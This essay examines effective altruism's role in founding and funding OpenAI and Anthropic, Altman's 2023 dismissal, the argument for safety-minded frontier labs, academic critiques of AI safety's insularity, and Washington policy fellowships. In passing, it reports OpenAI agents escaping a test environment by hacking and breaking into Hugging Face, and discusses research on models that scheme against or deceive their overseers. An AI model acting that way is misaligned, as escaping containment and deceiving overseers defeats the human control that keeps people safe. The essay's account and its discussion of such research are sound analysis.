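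Musk and Altman had both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and according to AFP, Musk helped create OpenAI to guard against the threat he saw in AI. But the movement's organisations weren't among the founding donors, who promised $1 billion between them. One of those donors, Thiel, had backed Yudkowsky's institute. The editorial in the Hindustan Times says that effective altruists helped start OpenAI, which is true mainly in the sense that its founders shared a worry that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spread.

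The movement had a clearer presence among the staff. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao (2025) writes that many people in what she calls OpenAI's "Safety clan" were early adherents of effective altruism.

### A $30 million partnership

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) sets out the terms. OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join its board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research and more analysis of future policy problems.

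Open Philanthropy cared more about this partnership than about what the money would buy. Its staff thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. They had at first disagreed with OpenAI about spreading AI widely, because they thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent misuse. By 2017 they knew of no clear remaining disagreements, though they expected new ones.

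The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which AI developers mattered most, so two of the people it consulted worked for one of the candidates. OpenAI may well have been the right choice, but an outsider would have wanted a more independent opinion.

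Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He thought the money meant little to OpenAI and that the real benefit was an endorsement from people known to worry about AI. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* likewise recalls that Altman would have been happy to have Open Philanthropy on board but didn't need it.

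OpenAI later said that its non-profit had received only about $130 million in donations altogether. The $30 million grant would be nearly a quarter of that, so it was more than a token contribution, though it was small compared with the $1 billion that donors had promised. OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere.

The effect of the board seat is just as hard to judge. The same commenter says Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, but that it is hard to know what would have happened without him. While he was on the board, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left the company.

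### Why did the board remove Altman?

The non-profit's board still controlled the business in November 2023. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explains that investors had no seats and that the directors were supposed to represent "humanity". The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner.

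On 17 November, the board dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity. But they needed two more votes to remove Altman and got them from D'Angelo and Sutskever, who had no comparable ties.

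Many people in Silicon Valley nevertheless blamed effective altruism at once. Roberts (2023) quoted one reaction that called the board's action a possible "EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI down). In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor who stood to lose money if the company collapsed, wrote of the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Neither he nor the people Roberts quoted had been present for the board's discussions.

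People who had worked with Altman mostly describe a loss of trust:

- WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board, found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. According to OpenAI's summary, it put the dismissal down to a breakdown in trust. The firm also found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that they acted hastily and that his conduct didn't require it.
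- Toner gave her account in May 2024, when, as Anderson (2024), in *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, reports, she broke her silence about the dismissal. She said Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, which had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.
- Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was not a director. She testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).
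- McCauley testified that the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also described growing doubts about whether the board could really oversee the business, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

McCauley's last point is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding if we treat honesty and safety as rival explanations. Directors who think their company might build something catastrophic will worry more about a chief executive who misleads them than other directors would. Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article by Hao, based on more than 90 interviews, in which the board's complaints include a breach of OpenAI's process for approving new models. Sutskever told three directors that he didn't think Altman should "have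 the finger on the button for AGI".

Beliefs about AI risk probably affected how seriously some of the directors took Altman's conduct. There is no good evidence that the movement planned his dismissal, or that the directors wanted to stop OpenAI from building AGI. Effective altruists disagree about this. In the comments on the forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, Matrice Jacobine argues that by the time Murati and Sutskever switched to Altman's side, everyone saw the conflict as a referendum on effective altruism and AI safety. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, replies that the board's side didn't see it that way, and that even a director with no interest in safety should fire a dishonest chief executive.

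The board made the coup theory easier to believe by giving the public almost no examples of what Altman had done. Toner and McCauley stood by their decision in a 2024 article for The Economist and called for government regulation, according to Business Insider. The 2026 trial ended in a verdict for Altman and OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk had accused them of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the jury didn't have to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

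### Anthropic's founders and first investors

From December 2020 onwards, seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. Dario Amodei became Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela Amodei its president.

Daniela and Dario Amodei had both known the movement from its early days. Daniela has said that her brother was a GiveWell fan in 2007 or 2008. He was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge, and he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee who was once married to MacAskill, was the 67th person to sign. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away most of their wealth, though this doesn't by itself make them effective altruists.

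The early money came largely from the movement's donors:

| Investor | Funding round | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | May 2021 | Led a round of $124 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | May 2021 | An undisclosed part of the same $124 million |
| Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues | April 2022 | About $500 million of a $580 million round |

By the spring of 2022, Bankman-Fried's group had supplied about 70 per cent of the $704 million that Anthropic had raised. FTX's administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying the exchange's creditors.

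The movement's donors mattered much less to Anthropic's later growth. Longterm Wiki puts Anthropic's total funding at over $37 billion by the time investors valued it at $350 billion, so the first two rounds made up less than 2 per cent. Amazon and Google became far larger backers. Without the early investors, Anthropic might have started more slowly or with different owners, but investors were keen on AI in 2021, so it might also have found the money elsewhere.

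Anthropic also gave people from the movement a formal role in its governance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, can choose a majority of the directors. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* lists its three members in 2025 as Zachary Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director at GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a charity GiveWell has long supported. Robinson is the strongest link to the movement, because he was leading one of its central organisations at the time.

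Few people had done more than Karnofsky to direct the movement's money towards AI risk. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on safety strategy, having by then married Daniela Amodei. The company had not announced the appointment, but Fortune (2025) noticed it on his LinkedIn profile.

### "A bit of an outdated term"

When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said she wasn't an expert on it, didn't identify with the label and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". More recently, Dario Amodei has said he isn't part of effective altruism.

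Many readers of the EA Forum found this evasive. One commenter quoted the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said they were both "excited about effective altruism". Others thought it was unfair to use someone's wedding page against her. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company, though much less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee pointed out that some of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists.

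It's misleading to suggest that Anthropic has little connection with the movement, given who founded it, funded it and sat on its trust, though the founders are entitled to reject the label, and people's views change. The founders also have obvious reasons to keep their distance. Bankman-Fried used effective altruism to promote himself, which hurt the movement, and the Trump administration now treats the connection as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

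### Why build it if it's dangerous?

Anthropic's founders feared advanced AI and set up a company to build it. Open Philanthropy had reasoned in a similar way about OpenAI. Their argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI fairly soon, whether or not careful people take part.
2. Some important safety research requires access to the most capable models.
3. A careful company near the front can influence its rivals and governments.
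4. It can earn and raise enough money to stay there without giving up its caution.
5. These benefits outweigh any extra danger it creates by speeding AI up.

If all five are true, people who worry about AI should help to build it.

The first premise, that others will go ahead, is much easier to accept now than when these companies began. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could name only two organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind, that were clearly aiming for transformative AI, doing leading research and employing top researchers. Each new company founded on this premise makes it more accurate for the next.

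The second premise is well supported for some kinds of research. According to the forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, Dario Amodei argued in 2022 that researchers need frontier models to study frontier safety problems. A researcher can't test how a highly capable agent deceives its overseers without access to such an agent. This is a good reason for safety researchers to work at a leading company, but it justifies founding another one only if the existing companies wouldn't let them do the research properly.

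The best example for the third premise comes from 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within about a year, apparently influenced by it. 80,000 Hours also thinks AI companies helped bring about the 2023 US executive order on AI. The main weakness of the companies' frameworks is that each company can rewrite its own.

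In its original safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

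The change follows naturally from the first three premises. If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, it loses its influence and its access to the best models, and a rival builds the dangerous system anyway. But a careless company in a close race could make the same argument. Outsiders who supported Anthropic because it had promised to stop now have a much weaker promise, which applies mainly when Anthropic is far enough ahead that a pause would do it little harm.

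This counts against the fourth premise, and so does Anthropic's growth. In 2022 Dario Amodei said the company should stay close to the state of the art but shouldn't race ahead, build bigger models than others or add to the hype. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, which is hard to justify for a company that intends to stay slightly behind. OpenAI's record is worse. It publicly promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Several senior staff left in 2024, reportedly because they weren't getting that computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

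### Did these companies speed up the race?

The fifth premise is the hardest to assess, because nobody can observe a world without OpenAI or Anthropic. But some direct evidence supports the charge that they sped up AI by competing with each other.

In 2023 Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic sped up the race before it had released a product. ChatGPT then led Google and others to spend far more on similar systems.

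Anthropic's defenders can point out that it had trained its first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. This sacrificed the chance to be first. But if the report about ChatGPT is right, Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent a race, because OpenAI was reacting to what Anthropic might do next.

Defenders also say that Google had the researchers, the computers and much of the underlying science, so chatbots would have arrived soon without either company. This is plausible, but a year or two could matter a great deal to people trying to solve a difficult research problem before a deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, and a new company brings powerful AI a year closer, which raises the chance to 11 per cent. To argue that the company made the world safer, defenders would then have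 to show that its research and influence removed more than one-eleventh of the danger.

Faster progress doesn't always increase the risk. 80,000 Hours explains that if AI research slowed down while chips kept improving, developers might later make a sudden jump by using the spare computing power. More gradual progress would give society time to adapt and researchers time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. OpenAI has used this argument to defend releasing AI early. 80,000 Hours points out that Altman undermined it by pursuing huge projects to increase the supply of computing power.

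Individual employees can also defend their work by arguing that each of them adds little to AI progress. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person increases the total effort by only about one part in 6,000. An adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes anonymously thinks the experience that person gains could help safety more than the small acceleration harms it. The adviser adds that the argument doesn't cover large labs or funders, so it doesn't apply to the people who founded Anthropic or to a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million.

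### Should effective altruists work there?

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about recommending jobs at leading AI companies. In an early version of its advice, reproduced in the forum post *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, it said "many roles" could do a great deal of good by reducing risk, and listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance among the advantages. In August 2024, after the crisis at OpenAI and the departures from its safety team, 80,000 Hours changed this to "some roles". It now says people probably shouldn't make the hope of influencing a company's culture a big part of their reason for joining.

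It still recommends some jobs in alignment research, information security and safety policy, even at a company that is making things worse overall. It advises against most others, including sales, marketing and work on making models more powerful, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. It acknowledges that some people disagree and think accelerating AI is never acceptable without a plan to make it safe.

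People often reply that the company would hire somebody else. 80,000 Hours isn't convinced, because a company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, and if the work is harmful, a person who does it better causes more harm.

People who take these jobs may also find it hard to leave. Pay is very high, and employees often earn shares by staying. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. New employees may come to worry less about AI because their colleagues are less worried. 80,000 Hours suggests keeping savings and friends outside the company and being ready to quit.

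80,000 Hours discloses a conflict of interest of its own. Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, and his wife owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its advice is still less favourable to the companies than one would expect if that conflict determined it.

A more recent appeal, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells people at the leading companies that their influence "may disappear soon" and urges them to use it. It says OpenAI made commitments about its political activities after employees complained. Its other examples are Jade Leung, who left OpenAI for the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left to found the group behind *AI 2027*.

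Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that AFP reports had more than 100 million views. Days later, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the growing risks justified a slowdown, though the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon's resignation prompted it.

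## Does one community have too much influence over AI safety research?

People who accuse effective altruists of speeding up AI often share the movement's fear of what AI could become. Other critics, mostly in universities, question that fear and ask how it spread so widely. They argue that one small community decides which dangers matter, pays for the research on them and judges the results. Many of these critics work in *AI ethics* or related fields. AI ethics studies the harms AI already causes. For example, hiring software trained mostly on white men's CVs may give other applicants lower scores, and police have arrested the wrong person after a mistaken face-recognition match.

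The dispute is partly about who gets to use the word "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, which would include a study of biased hiring software. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people in the field often think and talk about it in ways that don't fit this definition. If a foundation or government sets money aside for "AI safety", a narrower meaning could exclude the hiring study.

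### How the ideas spread

In April 2024 Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, and four co-authors published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal First Monday. She said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they began in 2022 by looking at what Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was funding. They also looked at 80,000 Hours' career advice and job board, and at forums where people post research without peer review. Ahmed has also interviewed people in the field, including for a second study of what alignment researchers do day to day.

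Researchers at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, analysed online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

The community's activities reinforce one another. A computer science student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus club, choose a career after reading forum debates about how to do the most good, and spend her evenings on papers that other members have posted. Forecasts that AGI is close make the work feel urgent. Members take these ideas with them into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

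Funding also attracted people with no prior commitment to these ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to take a semester off teaching and saw the money as just another grant.

The prize competitions are some evidence against the view that the community is closed. Future Fund (2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI. Open Philanthropy later received 135 entries in a similar contest, and separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of a tournament on existential risk. Both funders offered to pay people to challenge their views, although they still chose the questions and judged the answers.

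*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns of an "epistemic monoculture", in which people who learned from the same sources make the same mistakes. It notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can check their claims.

Ahmed and her co-authors give a convincing account of how the ideas spread. But most research fields have career advice, informal discussion and prizes, and the team deliberately didn't study other communities in depth. Without a comparison, they can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics.

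AI ethics researchers do some of the same things. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue in which the paper appeared, told Hendrix that the issue's contributors peer-reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said reviewers elsewhere had previously found some of the papers too negative or too quick to generalise about people. Reviewing each other's papers may have been a sensible way to publish unwelcome research, but AI safety researchers could defend their own forums in the same way.

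The community's influence outside its own institutions is less clear. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed points out that philanthropists pay to place journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that roughly a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. That is a large share for a field of a few thousand people, though still a minority. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) discusses an AI policy roadmap by a group of American senators, which included a section on guarding against AI's risks but made headlines for its focus on innovation.

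### How far apart are safety and ethics?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, measures how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the rest as mixed.

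Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers is 68.2 per cent.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but once against each field. Suppose there are 150 collaborations, with 70 inside safety, 55 inside ethics and 25 between them. Then 125 of the 150, or 83 per cent, stay within a field, and the percentages for the two fields are also close to the reported ones.

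This calculation works only if every author belongs to only one field, but Roytburg and Miller found that 51 per cent of the authors in the network had worked on both subjects. They describe the 83 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but they seem to have assigned the mixed authors to one side or left them out. Either choice makes the two fields look more separate than they are.

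They also compared the network with versions in which they had shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random:

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest paths that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

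The first row is good evidence of a moderate gap. The other rows are weaker evidence that contact between the fields depends on an unusually small number of people. This is because a few prolific authors connect the whole network, so most paths would pass through them whatever subjects they worked on.

Roytburg and Miller trace the gap to two complaints. Ethics researchers think speculation about extinction takes money and talent away from helping people AI is harming now. Engineers find it hard to turn a demand for "justice" into a change to a model.

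The study identifies safety researchers by the words in their papers, and these researchers may have nothing to do with effective altruism, so it doesn't measure the movement's influence. Neither field dominates at these conferences, with 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers. However, Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, where the movement's researchers publish much of their work.

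### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a much broader accusation. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Torres spent ten years in the circles they now criticise, working largely on AI safety. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and the next three groups have related hopes about life extension, superintelligence and settling space.

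In their 2024 paper in First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of that tradition remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the builders use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

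Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half the reason the leading AI companies exist. In Torres's account, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of this set of beliefs, and without it "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

Torres is right that profit doesn't fully explain how these companies began. Hassabis spoke at Bostrom's institute when DeepMind was new, OpenAI's co-chairs both recommended Bostrom's book, and Anthropic's first large investors came from the movement. But the ambition to build machines with human intelligence is older than most of the beliefs the acronym covers. The researchers who named the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s already hoped to simulate every feature of human intelligence. Fear of the result is old too. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener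 that machines might come to dominate people.

The acronym also makes the groups look more united than they were. GiveWell's founders were looking for good charities, and Karnofsky spent years arguing against donations to Yudkowsky's institute. Many effective altruists still reject longtermism. Ahmed's answer draws on the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes "public" effective altruism from "core" effective altruism. In her account, respectable causes such as animal welfare attract newcomers, who later meet more contentious ideas about AI and transhumanism. Surveys partly fit this account, since highly engaged members care more about AI. But global health still receives around half of the movement's money, which is more than one would expect if it were mainly a way to attract newcomers.

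The link to eugenics also raises a logical problem, because an idea's origins don't show that it is wrong. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two founders of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but that isn't a reason to stop calculating correlations. Gebru and Torres partly avoid this objection by also claiming that the eugenicists' attitudes survive. Supporting that claim requires evidence about what the people building AGI today believe and how those beliefs affect their products. Biased systems alone aren't enough evidence, because a company with no interest in transhumanism can produce biased hiring software by training it on biased data.

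Another problem with the label is that people inside the supposed bundle want opposite things. Yudkowsky's institute campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, while OpenAI is trying to build it. Torres replies that the worldview has a utopian side and an apocalyptic side, and that both treat superintelligence as the most important event in history. This is a fair description of what they share, but a label that covers both sides is of little use for predicting what someone will do.

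Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop proper safety procedures. Burrell gave Hendrix the example of a system that only diagnoses disease, which its makers have a much better chance of understanding and controlling. Readers can accept this advice even if they reject Gebru and Torres's account of the history. On this practical question, the two are closer to Yudkowsky's institute than their other disagreements suggest, since both sides want companies to stop trying to build AGI.

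### Friends, funders and reviewers

Much of the reporting on the field's insularity comes from Transformer, a publication about AI that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which is part of the network it criticises. The criticism is more credible because it goes against the journalists' financial interest, but that interest also gives them a reason to be gentle.

AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often share homes as well as donors and offices. Transformer gives the example of Paul Christiano, who left the Alignment Research Center and went on to lead safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts in good faith. Academics also marry each other, and any small field will have close friendships, but many people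 in AI safety are supposed to be checking companies where their friends and partners work.

Close ties can also narrow what researchers choose to study. Mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of how neural networks work internally, became very popular with young safety researchers. Hendrycks called this emphasis "misguided" and blamed it on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complained that the newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods. At least one large team, Google DeepMind's, has since pulled back from some of its work on the subject.

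Researchers often publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. New members of the Alignment Forum must earn the trust of existing ones, and a job in alignment isn't enough. LessWrong's users are not very varied. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, 56.5 per cent work in computing and 63.9 per cent accept consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. When Krueger, the Montreal professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

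A 2025 paper that Transformer quotes compares research on AI *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its overseers, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. Psychologists taught chimpanzees hand signs and reported that the animals could form sentences. One team later reviewed its videos of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that he was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts and copying their signs. The teachers cared about Nim and wanted the project to work, so they saw more in his signing than was there.

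The 2025 paper argues that AI safety researchers could make the same kind of mistake. Most claims about scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed that dangerous AI was near, so they may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The paper treats scheming as a serious concern and calls for better evidence for that reason. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody can dismiss harmful behaviour by AI agents as imaginary, but researchers can still misread why an agent did what it did.

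Some effective altruists share these worries. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that many people who recruit for the field aren't experts, and that newcomers may accept the conclusion without understanding the reasons or meeting strong counterarguments. *Disciplined iconoclasm* reports that the philosopher David Thorstad, a persistent critic of the movement, favours academic publishing over blogs and forums because it subjects ideas to more rigorous scrutiny.

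### Speed, neglect and being right

Safety researchers defend their reliance on one another and on online forums partly by pointing to the weaknesses of academia. Universities mostly ignored the subject for years, so the people who cared about it had to talk to one another. Peer review in computer science is slow and unpaid, and enough reviewers now use ChatGPT to write their reviews that a major machine learning conference has publicly condemned the practice. Forum discussions can be detailed and take days instead of months. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

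This is a good argument for publishing quickly, but it doesn't justify showing work only to friends. A researcher can post a paper today and pay an outside critic to look for flaws in it next month.

Defenders also say that the community deserves influence because it saw the danger early. Some of its early warnings have held up well, such as a warning on LessWrong that people would let reliable software act on its own. Yudkowsky was also right to doubt that people could keep a powerful AI locked in a computer, although he worried that it would persuade someone to release it, and OpenAI's agents instead escaped from their test environment by hacking.

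These successes are easier to remember than the failures, such as the apparent belief at Yudkowsky's institute that its own staff might build AGI first. Judging the group's record fairly would require a list of forecasts compiled before anyone knew the results. A group that is right about how capable AI will become may still be wrong that AI will cause extinction, a kind of prediction that by its nature has no track record.

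In the forum discussion *The AI people have been right a lot*, a long-standing sceptic questions how much credit the community deserves for the world's concern about AI. The sceptic argues that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made superintelligent machines familiar, so the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings after recent progress in AI even if the community had never existed. The sceptic also sees no clear evidence that the community's work has changed the course of AI for the better.

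The films made the idea familiar, but they didn't train researchers or pay for tests of real systems. The sceptic's last point is harder to answer. The people who warned about advanced AI also helped fund and staff the companies building it, so even if all their forecasts were correct, that wouldn't show their influence had been good.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, an editorial in the scientific journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The complaint assumes that concern about one danger reduces concern about the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that assumption with 10,800 people in three online experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States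 and Britain.

One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening human survival. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. "Significant" means that the result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

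| Rating | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms, if they occur (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

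The headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but didn't consistently make them worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The only result that supports the editors of Nature is the fall of 0.42 points in the May experiment, which just missed the usual threshold for significance and didn't recur in the larger June experiment.

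Hoes and Gilardi therefore provide good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that a frightening headline makes readers worry less about other dangers. But they tested a few headlines, not years of coverage. Their participants could also rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, citing Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

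*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps needed to show that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. Critics say, for instance, that such talk increases hype and investment. They would need to show that the talk caused the investment and that the investment drew attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. More investment could even increase attention to present harms, because companies with valuable brands have more to lose from a scandal.

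Ahmed says that work on AGI and its dangers gets far more money than work on everyday harms. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that funding for one reduced funding for the other. Coefficient and similar donors choose between causes such as AI safety, pandemics and malaria. If they had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have bought more bed nets rather than paid for audits of hiring software.

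Attention is a better candidate, because officials and journalists who cover AI have limited time. Ahmed told Overthink that fears about AI-designed biological weapons, which shaped part of the 2023 American executive order on AI, had taken energy from more ordinary kinds of regulation. But the same order had a section on discrimination and civil rights, so officials addressed both, at least in that case.

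## Why did the movement become a target in American politics?

People in Washington have argued about the movement's influence since October 2023. That month, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think-tanks. The critics Bordelon interviewed feared that Congress would focus on extinction and neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. By September 2026 the Pentagon was posting slogans against the movement for almost the opposite reason, because the Trump administration wanted to avoid new rules that might slow AI companies down.

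### The Horizon fellows

The specialists were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people who understand AI or biotechnology and helps them find a post in Washington, usually for one or two years. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a non-profit to pay the salary of someone who works in Congress or a federal agency, so the host office gets an expert for free. The office's own staff supervise the fellow's work, and offices often offer fellows a permanent job afterwards.

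Horizon's fellowship began as a programme of Open Philanthropy, which spent $2,869,940 on the 2022 group. Open Philanthropy's grant page names all 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten went to think-tanks and other non-profits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. By October 2023 Horizon had fellows with the three senators working most closely on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then majority leader. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

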